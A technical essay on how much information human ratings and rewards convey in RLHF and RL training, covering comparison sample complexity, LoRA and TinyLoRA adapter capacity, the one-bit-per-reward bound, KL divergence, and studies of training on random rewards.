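With comparisons, the difficulty often comes from a poor choice of opponent. Suppose one of two answers has a score of 8 and the other a score of 10, and the learner wants to know which is which. If it compares one of them with a reference answer that has a score of 0, the chance that the answer beats the reference is 99.97% if its score is 8 and 99.995% if its score is 10. The comparison carries 0.00009 bits, or about 11,000 ratings per bit. Comparing the two answers directly gives 0.47 bits, or about two ratings per bit.

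*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses this observation to remove the exponential factor. Its method, SE-POPO, trains in stages and draws one answer in each pair, the opponent, from the previous stage's policy, so the opponent improves along with the policy. It also adds a bonus to DPO for trying answers that might have a high chance of beating the opponent, whereas earlier methods gave the bonus for answers that might have a high reward. The proof relies on showing that if the opponent's score is within one point of the best, an answer's shortfall in reward is at most 20 times the reward range times its shortfall in win probability. The number of ratings needed then grows only as a power of the reward range.

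The proof covers Bradley-Terry ratings with bounded rewards. In experiments with language models, SE-POPO outperformed the baseline methods, including those with other exploration bonuses. The result suggests that comparisons with the fixed baseline policy used by Du and colleagues become less informative as the trained policy improves relative to it.

### Penalties and winner-only ratings

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gets faster rates by measuring regret against a different target, the best policy under the usual penalty for leaving the base policy. Its learner fits a model to the ratings so far, adopts the policy that would be best if the model were correct, and compares that policy's answers with answers from the base policy. The learner uses neither exploration bonuses nor pessimism. Regret grows as log T. With suitable data collected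 beforehand, the number of comparisons needed to reach a loss of ε is proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². These results hold for the Bradley-Terry model and for preferences that contain cycles.

The penalty makes near-ties much less important. If two answers are equally common in the base policy and their scores are close, the best policy under the penalty gives them nearly equal probabilities. A learner that gets their order wrong therefore produces almost the same policy. More generally, the loss is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated scores, so a small loss doesn't require very accurate scores.

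The regret bound in this guarantee also contains an exponential factor, e^η, where η is the inverse of the penalty's strength and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy changes the base policy's probability for any output by at most this same factor, or 1.44η bits. The factor is 2.7 at η = 1 but 22,000 at η = 10, so the fast rate is useful mainly when the penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy. The bound also contains the logarithm of the number of candidate preference models, which is the number of bits needed to identify one of them.

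Another extension has raters see several outputs and pick only the best. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies how many such picks it takes to rank a fixed set of items, allowing mistakes only between items whose scores differ by less than ε. In the model, random noise with variance at most V affects the rater's impression of each item independently. The noise distribution must be log-concave, as the normal and logistic distributions are.

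In the worst case, the number of responses needed is proportional to V/ε² if raters rank all the items, and to V/(P_min ε²) if they name only the winner, where P_min is the chance that the least popular item wins. Alovisetti and colleagues give algorithms that match both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

This difference is much larger than the maximum number of bits per answer suggests, which is 4.58 for a ranking of four outputs and 2 for a pick. If two of the four outputs have scores near 6 and the other two have scores near 0, in a Bradley-Terry model extended to four choices, only about one pick in 400 names either of the weak outputs. Nearly all the picks therefore provide information about the strong pair. Picks are enough to find the best output, but they are a poor way to train a reward model that must also tell a bad answer from a worse one.

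### Do the theorems apply to large neural networks?

The upper bounds mostly do not give usable numbers for large networks. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, as if a developer trained only the last layer of a reward model, though they note that the developers of InstructGPT could train the features too. If we count every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model as a feature, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 700 billion comparisons, ignoring constants. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of that size on far fewer, so the number of weights is evidently the wrong value for d. A base model already represents many useful features, so the ratings may have to determine only a few directions, but we cannot use the theorem to count them in advance.

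Other measures of complexity have similar problems. The eluder dimension can be much larger than the number of bits in the target. For the policy that must refuse one topic out of 1,000, the target takes 10 bits, but the eluder dimension is about 1,000 because the rating for each new topic could still be a surprise. In the bound of Wu and colleagues, an adapter with a million 16-bit weights allows up to 2^16,000,000 candidate models. The logarithm of that number is 16 million bits, far more than most rating datasets could supply.

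Several of these theorems also assume that the true reward or preference model is among the candidates and that the learner can find the best-fitting one. A single Bradley-Terry reward cannot represent cyclic preferences, and training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding the best fit. Chen and colleagues point out that some earlier exploration methods require solving intractable optimisation problems, so the experiments often tested simplified versions that the proofs don't cover.

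The near-tie calculation has none of these limitations, because it depends only on the ratings and not on the system trained on them. If people prefer one output to another by 51 to 49, a network with no prior information about which one they prefer needs thousands of ratings of that pair to find out, just as a simple tally would. It needs fewer only if it has learned something relevant from other pairs or from the text it was trained on.

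## How much of the feedback ends up in the weights

A policy can keep only as much of what the ratings convey as its trainable weights have room for. Developers often train only an adapter, a small add-on to a frozen model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (a/r) B A

where a is a fixed scale and training changes only A and B. If W has m rows and k columns, then B is m by r and A is r by k, so the adapter has r(m + k) parameters for that matrix instead of the m × k that full fine-tuning would change. The number r is the adapter's rank. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million.

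### Measuring an adapter's capacity

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how many bits an adapter can hold by training adapters to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a list of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and knowledge of language could not help to predict it. If the trained model gives a sequence a surprisal of 300 bits, the adapter has stored the other 404. For random sequences left out of training, the same subtraction gave less than 0.25 bits each. They trained on larger and larger sets of sequences and took the highest total of stored bits as the adapter's capacity.

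| What they trained, on a model with 2.2 million parameters | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. They were still improving when training stopped, so these figures are lower bounds.

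The number of bits stored per parameter varies between experiments. The method comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for whole models, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in other small models. An adapter on an untrained, random network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network could not make any token much more likely than the rest. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scales the network's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a pretrained network with the same addition. An adapter's capacity therefore doesn't depend on what the base model has learned.

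### Schulman's count

In September 2025, John Schulman of Thinking Machines counted bits to explain why reinforcement learning might need only a small adapter. The team had trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition math problems from the MATH dataset, sampling 32 answers to each. If each pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit, the whole run supplies at most about 320,000 bits. The team's rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 6 million bits, roughly 19 times the most the rewards can supply.

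The true figure is probably well below 320,000 bits. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about this count, considers problems with a single correct answer. If the samples for a problem contain M different answers, at most one of them is correct, so the rewards can come out in only M + 1 ways and carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. If all 32 answers differ, the limit is 5.04 bits per problem, or about 50,000 for the run. If there are only three different answers, the limit is 2 bits per problem.

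The experiments matched the prediction. On MATH and on GSM8K, which consists of primary-school word problems, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. Schulman's team chose a Llama model because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. Adapters of different ranks followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning, and the models all learned to backtrack and check their own work.

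Rank did matter with SFT, where low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Schulman estimates that memorising ordinary training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. At that rate, 6 million tokens would fill the rank-1 adapter.

A match with full fine-tuning does not confirm the count. For a Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with three kinds of reward: one per answer, one per reasoning step, and one per token from a larger teacher model. If information sets the rank that training needs, denser rewards should need a higher rank, but rank 1 roughly matched full fine-tuning with all three. Its accuracy was 55.0% against 55.3% with one reward per answer, and 42.7% against 42.0% with one per token. With one per step,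 every run collapsed because the policy learned to write more and more steps and no final answer, but rank 1 had come close to full fine-tuning before that.

The experiment is too weak to support Gernitis's conclusion that the capacity hypothesis is false. Each run used 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, so the densest reward gave at most 2.5 million scores, many of them predictable. A rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits, so even the densest signal may have fit. The test also used only 100 problems, too few to detect a difference of two or three points. But the project shows that rank 1 can match full fine-tuning when the feedback is hundreds of times denser than one bit per answer, so Schulman could have got the same result even if his count had been far too low.

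### Thirteen parameters

If a run supplies at most 320,000 bits, 3 million parameters may be far more than it needs. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built an adapter called TinyLoRA that can shrink to a single parameter. It changes each weight matrix as follows:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits W into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly W acts along each. TinyLoRA keeps the top two directions. Each P is a 2-by-2 matrix of random numbers, fixed before training. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which every matrix in the model can share.

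An update of 13 parameters at 16 bits each takes up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. After GRPO training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% with this update and 95% with 120 parameters. With SFT, it scored only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

GRPO sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 rewards. At most 208 bits of information from those rewards ended up in the weights, or about 0.002 bits per reward. The update is too small to store the answers to the training problems, since 208 bits is only about 0.03 bits per problem.

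*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a theorem that limits how much worse a policy does on new problems than on its training problems. Like Cao's upper bound, the theorem comes from PAC-Bayes theory, but its limit grows with the number of bits needed to describe the update. For a 208-bit update and 7,500 training problems, the limit is about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

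#### The starting score

It is much less clear how much the 13 parameters improved the model. Morris and colleagues say in the text that the untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K, which makes the gain 15 points. In their results table, the untrained model scores 88.2% and the trained model 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The table's starting scores come from another paper and include 76.0% for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

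In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested the same 7B model with the same kind of adapter. The model scored 91.7% before any training, and GRPO with up to 16 parameters changed this by no more than 0.1 points. They trained on harder problems than GSM8K, so this isn't an exact replication. But across the six benchmarks both teams used, their untrained model averaged 51.4%, while Morris and colleagues report 50.1% after training 13 parameters. The teams used different test settings, such as maximum answer length, which may account for much of the reported gain.

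Whether SFT helped also depends on the starting score. SFT with 13 parameters improved the model by 7 points if it began at 76%, but made it worse if it began at 88%. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT needs a larger update because it has to reproduce every detail of the given solutions, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. Those solutions were also written by someone else, whereas GRPO trained on the policy's own text. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of who wrote the text, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

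The evidence that a few parameters can matter is better for models without instruction training. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.5% of a set of MATH problems when Kulkarni and colleagues sampled its answers at random. Training four parameters with GRPO raised this by 6.9 points, compared with 28.5 points for an ordinary adapter with 81 million parameters. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models, training up to four parameters added at most 1.9 points.

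Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with a search that tries different values for the four numbers, guided only by how many of 256 problems each resulting policy solves. Each count carries at most 8 bits, so a search of about 500 trials receives at most about 4,000 bits, while GRPO received a reward for each of about 100,000 answers. The search gained 10.3 points, more than GRPO did, so nearly all of the information that GRPO's rewards could have carried was unnecessary for a gain of this size.

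#### Random projections and the learning-rate sweep

The 26 bytes are useless without the base model and the random matrices. The random matrices contain no information about mathematics, because a program generated them before training began, and anyone with the program and its random seed can generate them again. They let a few numbers change many weights. There are only 13 numbers, so the weight matrices have to share them, and each number changes several large matrices at once.

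Whether the random directions include a useful one is partly luck. Kulkarni and colleagues found that gains on one Qwen model varied widely between draws. Keeping the best of 1,000 draws would add up to 10 bits of information to the update, and choosing among training seeds adds information in the same way. Morris and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by averaging over three random seeds.

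They did select the learning rate, though, by trying seven values at each adapter size and reporting the best. This choice can pass at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits to the policy, but its effect on the reported score may matter more. If all seven rates were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 1.35 standard errors above the average. That would hardly affect a gain of 15 points, but it could be a noticeable part of a gain of 3.6.

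The size of an update limits how much information it can store, but the feedback needed to find it can contain far more. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter with pass/fail rewards, then used the resulting policy to teach a much smaller adapter, with feedback on every token. The small adapter kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. When they trained the small adapter directly on pass/fail rewards, the accuracy their theorem could guarantee was 15% lower on average.

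### What SFT and GRPO store

An adapter's size sets only an upper limit on how much information it stores. To measure how much training puts there, Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with SFT and with GRPO, using the same rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters. Each method made three passes over 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Accuracy rose from 77% to between 93.5% and 96% with SFT, and to 94% with GRPO.

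Learning to add makes all correct answers less surprising to the policy, including those to additions it wasn't trained on. So Tan and colleagues measured how many more bits the adapter saved on the 2,000 training answers than on 2,000 unseen ones. Some of this difference could come from one set being easier, so they subtracted the difference found in adapters trained on other additions. This left about 193 bits specific to the training examples for SFT and about 57 for GRPO.

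Both amounts are tiny. GRPO training used 48,000 rewards, and the adapter stored about one bit of example-specific information for every 840 of them, though it could hold several million bits. The three-to-one ratio is rough because the correction for SFT varied by 36 bits between runs. The measure also excludes whatever the adapters learned about addition in general, which is what a developer wants them to learn.

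In a second task, the policy had to read an entry, such as an ID number, from a record in the prompt. Tan and colleagues planted secrets among the training examples, such as a two-digit code for a user whose record was not in the prompt. The policy could give the code only if the adapter had stored it. With SFT, the adapter stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit ones, while with GRPO it stored none.

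### How GRPO stores an answer it has never been shown

The policy can learn addition answers several digits long from one-bit rewards because it samples the digits itself and the rewards only select among its answers. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer, 632, a probability of 1/8. It eventually writes 632 and receives a pass, and the update then raises the probability of all three digits at once. If this happens often enough, the answer's surprisal falls from 3 bits to nearly zero, and the adapter has stored it.

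This works only for answers that the policy sometimes writes. The eight-digit secrets are random, so even a policy that guessed only eight-digit numbers would have one chance in 90 million per guess. The policy made 384 guesses at the most frequent of these secrets. The rewards for all 384 could carry about 0.0001 bits about a secret of 26.4 bits, so no training method could have learned the secret from those rewards. SFT could learn it because its training text contained the secret.

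The two-digit secrets are a different case, although Tan and colleagues also explain these with the one-bit argument. A code that appeared 64 times got 1,536 guesses, up to 10 of them correct. One correct guess identifies the code, so for some secrets the rewards had conveyed all 6.6 bits. GRPO did not store them because its updates were too small. The surprisal of the code guessed correctly ten times fell by 0.48 bits, and on average these secrets ended at 8.9 bits, still worse than the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess among 100 codes. The measure counts storage only below 6.6 bits, so "none" here means too little to beat a uniform guess. GRPO also used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With longer training or other settings, it might have stored these codes.

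### What the one-bit bound covers

Thinking Machines' argument for the bound looks at one update at a time. Let R be the unknown rule that decides which outputs pass, and let A be the number by which training multiplies the update, such as the reward minus the group's mean. The direction of the update, S, depends only on the text and the current policy. Given everything that happened earlier in training, the policy wrote that text without any further information about R. The update G is S multiplied by A, so by the data-processing inequality

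I(G; R | past) ≤ I(A; R | S, past) ≤ H(A | past)

If A depends on one pass/fail result, it can carry at most one bit about R. In GRPO, A depends on the results of the whole group, so a group of 16 answers can convey at most 16 bits. The gradient may have billions of entries, but multiplying by A to get them adds no information about R. For n rewards, the limits add up to n bits, which matches the earlier count of at most 2ⁿ final policies.

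The bound holds only on average, because a rare pass, like any surprising rating, can carry many bits.

The bound also covers only information about R. Suppose a policy has 1,024 equally likely ways to phrase an answer, and each has an even chance of being acceptable to the rater. The policy writes one, the rater accepts it, and training makes the policy use that phrasing every time. The weights now identify one phrasing out of 1,024, which is 10 bits. Only one of these bits is about what the rater accepts, and the other nine record which phrasing the policy happened to sample. An adapter can therefore store well over one bit per reward. The bound also doesn't limit how much the policy's behaviour changes.

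The proof assumes that the text tells the learner nothing about R. SFT on a person's demonstrations breaks this assumption, because the person knew the target when choosing the words. *sft v rl* calculates that a good example carries log₂(1/α) bits if the policy would have produced a good one with probability α, which is 10 bits if α is 1/1,024. The assumption can also fail for a policy that uses tools. If a program under test returns an error message that reveals what the hidden checks require, the message becomes part of the text and can carry many bits before any reward arrives.

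Giving a separate pass/fail reward for every token raises the limit from one bit per attempt to one bit per token. Schulman notes that a learner trained to predict its surroundings as well as to earn reward could learn much more per attempt, and that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients.

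## Why information received and behaviour changed are different quantities

A training rule could use a single rating to set the language of every future answer, with French after a thumbs-up and English after a thumbs-down. If both ratings are equally likely, the rating carries one bit. If the base policy chooses between the two languages with equal probability for each answer, a policy that always uses French diverges from it by 1 bit per answer. The divergences of independent answers add up, so the total is 1,000 bits after a thousand answers and grows without limit as the number of answers increases.

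The rating chose between two policies, and the training rule did the moving. An identity separates these two effects. Let R be the full record of ratings, π_R the policy that training produces from it, and π̄ the average of these policies, weighted by how likely each record is. For any set of answers Y,

average of D(π_R ‖ π_base) = I(R; Y) + D(π̄ ‖ π_base)

The first term on the right is what an observer could learn about the ratings by reading the answers, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the ratings. The second term is the change we could predict before seeing any ratings, and it has no such limit. For a thousand answers in the language example, the terms are 1 bit and 999 bits. The observer learns the rating from the first answer and nothing more about it from the other 999. The 999 bits come from the rule that all the answers must be in the same language, which applies whichever rating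 is given.

This agrees with the bound of 2ⁿ final policies for n ratings, which doesn't limit how far any of them is from the base.

### Keeping the best of n answers

A rating can also change the policy by less than one bit. In best-of-n sampling, the base policy writes n answers and a rater or reward model keeps the best. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the KL divergence to measure "how much optimization we have done" with this method. In a simpler procedure, the policy keeps writing until an answer falls in an acceptable set. The divergence is then the surprisal of that set, so if one answer in eight is acceptable, an average of eight ratings produces 3 bits of change. *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly defines optimization by how unlikely a random choice is to do equally well.

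To find the divergence for best-of-n, rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is the derivative of this, nuⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the base policy's probability for an answer at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n selects. In natural units, each worth 1.44 bits, it is

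ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln u averages −1/n for the selected answers.

With n = 2, the policy shifts by 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per answer, although the choice between two answers carries a full bit. The other 0.72 bits describe the rejected answer, which the choice shows scored lower than the selected one, and they are lost when the developer discards that answer. With n = 16, the choice carries 4 bits and the policy shifts by 2.65 bits.

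The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula, which others had used as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, the exact divergence is 1 − H(1/2ⁿ) bits, which is consistent with a base policy that has two equally likely outputs. This divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

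If a person makes every choice, a thousand best-of-two answers require a thousand ratings and shift the policy by 279 bits in total. The language switch produced 1,000 bits of change from one rating. With a reward model, best-of-two can also produce more bits of change than there were ratings, because a reward model trained on a fixed number of ratings can be used to choose between any number of answer pairs, with each choice adding at most 0.28 bits.

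### What a controller gains by looking

Control theory has a result that seems to tie change to information much more tightly. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask how much entropy a controller can remove from a system by acting on it. Let X be the state of the system beforehand and C what the controller has observed. Then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller can remove if it observes the system first. ΔH_open is the most entropy that a controller can remove without observing the system, using any fixed action and starting from any distribution. Each bit of information gained by observing therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

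The bound holds because observation reduces the controller's uncertainty about the state by I(X; C) bits on average, and the controller's action can then remove at most ΔH_open more. For each observation the controller takes a fixed action, just as a blind controller would if it started from the narrower distribution. Anyone who did not see the observation is at least as uncertain as the controller about the final state, so the bound holds for them too.

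In Touchette and Lloyd's example, the system is one random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping it without looking doesn't change those odds. A controller that sees the bit can make sure it ends up as 0, which removes one bit of entropy. But a controller that could also set the bit to 0 directly wouldn't need to see it. Similarly, a developer can train a policy to answer only in French without consulting a rater. The theorem limits only how much observation adds to the total change.

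In some systems, acting without information about the system's state only increases uncertainty. If every available action doubles the uncertainty about a chaotic system at each step, ΔH_open is −1 bit, and the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. The theorem covers a single action, and training a language model is a much longer process. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers with memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

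dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, takes up a related question that John Wentworth asked on LessWrong, an online forum. Wentworth considered a controller with a randomly chosen goal, and defined its bits of optimisation as the most that anyone could learn about the goal from the outcome. Does observing k more bits allow at most k more bits of optimisation? The flipped bit fits this conjecture. The controller can produce whichever value it wants if it sees the starting value, but has no influence over the outcome otherwise.

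A password lock is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the controller submits a guess at a random 50-bit password along with a message of a million bits, and the message appears only if the guess is right. The controller achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimisation without the password and about a million bits with it. Even a one-bit password is enough. If the message is 1,000 bits, a controller that can't see the password guesses right half the time and achieves about 500 bits, while one that sees it achieves 1,000. The gain grows without limit as the message gets longer, so dr s concludes that one bit of information can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimisation.

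The lock is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, even though the controller can remove far more entropy than the information it observes. Suppose the message overwrites a memory that contains a million random bits. A controller that has seen the password can set the whole memory to zeros, which removes a million bits of entropy after an observation of only 50 bits. The theorem allows this because ΔH_open is also a million bits. A blind controller could do the same if the password always had one fixed value. The theorem bounds the entropy removed from the system relative to the best case for blind action, whereas Wentworth's question is about the controller's ability to choose among outcomes, relative to a blind controller that faces the same unknown password.

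Neither result allows ratings to convey more about a target than they contain. The controller at the lock already knew its million-bit goal and needed to learn only the password. A policy has to learn the goal itself from the ratings, apart from whatever the base policy or the developer supplies. The lock shows that a few bits can release a large change when the content of the change is already in place. (The next section covers what base models have in place.)

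### Training on random rewards

Random rewards test the distinction because they carry no information about the target. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a coin toss sets each reward, the reward has no mutual information with the correctness of the answer, given the prompt and everything earlier in training. They imagine replacing the answer key with a different one while keeping all the random draws the same. No step of training uses the key, so the swap changes nothing in training.

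In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
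| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

They also varied the chance of a reward. Chances of 70%, 30% and 0.1% eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points. With a chance of zero, every answer got the same reward and the model did not change. The effect depended heavily on the model. Of the ten models they tested, those from the Llama and OLMo2 families mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for something other than the correct answer led to anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

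Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from a change in style. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points. A prompt that made the model start with a sentence about using Python added 15 points without any training.

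The change in style also gives a minimum for the policy shift. The rise from 65% to 95.6% is a divergence of 0.40 bits, and by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the old and new distributions over full answers must average at least that much. The policy therefore moved by at least 400 bits per thousand answers, even though the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct.

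#### Why coin tosses can push in one direction

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that random rewards should leave the policy unchanged on average, because the expected policy gradient is zero. In their experiments with Qwen models, two methods that follow this gradient closely kept performance flat, but GRPO improved the policy with one random seed and made it worse with another. When they tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, the policy drifted towards whichever the base policy already favoured.

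Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops training from pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token at 10% reaches this limit at 12%, but a token at 85% would reach it only at 102%, so the limit never applies. Random updates can therefore favour whatever the policy already tends to write. When they removed clipping in three different ways, results no longer improved consistently but rose or fell depending on the seed.

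Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. They calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But random updates mostly cancel out, so a smaller correction that always points in the same direction could catch up. After 300 steps, random updates add up to about √300 ≈ 17 times the size of one update, and a steady correction one-seventeenth as large could have reached the same total.

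Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, random rewards remove an average of 4 units of learning signal from the correct answers, compared with 1.75 units if 14 are correct. But accurate rewards would have supplied the same amounts, so the average signal in favour of correct answers is zero in both cases. The calculation can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. Even so, Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable and the score collapsed.

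#### Memorised answers and low starting scores

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 but found no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems, where accurate rewards did help. (The accurate reward there was a score between 0 and 1, so it also gave more detailed feedback than a coin toss could.)

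They also found that much of the gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without its chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported starting scores that were too low. Shao and colleagues write in the 2026 revision of the *Spurious Rewards* abstract that gains from random rewards can be large on Qwen models without reflecting "genuine capability improvements".

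Wu and colleagues' measurements also show that a larger change in the policy does not mean a larger gain in score. After training with random rewards, the model's score rose on MATH-500 but not on the arithmetic problems, although the policy changed less on MATH-500. The model's new answers overlapped with its earlier ones by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 on MATH-500, compared with about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems, and the KL divergence was also lower on MATH-500.

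Memorised test problems cannot explain all the results. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards can work without contamination if the model is already good at the task. Mao and colleagues found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems with OLMo-2, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. One experiment compared a version from the end of the main pretraining stage with a slightly later one that had also trained on some more carefully selected data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Both versions received the same information, so the difference in behaviour must have come from the versions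 themselves.

The prompt can also supply information that the reward lacks. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and trained a later version with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without the instruction no run exceeded 23%. Picking the best of 32 runs by accuracy can add as many as 5 bits of information about correctness, so average gains are safer evidence than these maximums.

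*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The distinction between information and change holds whatever the cause, because the policy changed even though the rewards contained nothing about which answers were correct.

### Steerability and side effects

Steerability depends on the mutual information between the overseer's target and the trained policy. To estimate it, a developer could choose targets at random, train a policy for each, and test how well someone can identify the target from the policy's answers. If the rewards were random, that person could only guess. Mao and colleagues found that training with random rewards offers little control over the outcome. Across twelve versions of OLMo-2 from the later stage, the average effect ranged from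 a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. In the version that gained most, four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the improvement.

KL divergence measures the whole change, including the part the overseer wanted. To isolate side effects, we can subtract from it the smallest shift that would have met the target. In Dymetman's example with five outputs, the policy that always gives the first output has moved 2.32 bits further than the target required and has lost two acceptable outputs.

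The size of the change also depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. From the new policy to the base, best-of-16 shifts the policy by at most 2.65 bits. The divergence from the base to the new policy measures how surprising the base policy's usual answers have become. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit for it of n − 1 − ln n nats, or 17.6 bits for n = 16. This second number is more relevant to an overseer who worries about losing old behaviours.

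Neither direction of the divergence measures harm. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the policy shifts by only 0.0085 bits per answer, while a harmless change of language can shift it by 1 bit or more. Penalizing divergence does not guarantee a good result either. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that when a reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty and still be no more useful than the base policy.

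## What the base model contributes

A few ratings can change a policy greatly if the base policy already produces the desired behaviour some of the time. If a share α of the base policy's outputs show the behaviour, its surprisal is −log₂ α bits. This is also the smallest shift from the base policy that makes every output show the behaviour.

A rater who can only judge the policy's own outputs has to wait an average of 1/α outputs for the behaviour to appear. The wait therefore doubles with each extra bit in log₂(1/α), the information needed to select the behaviour.

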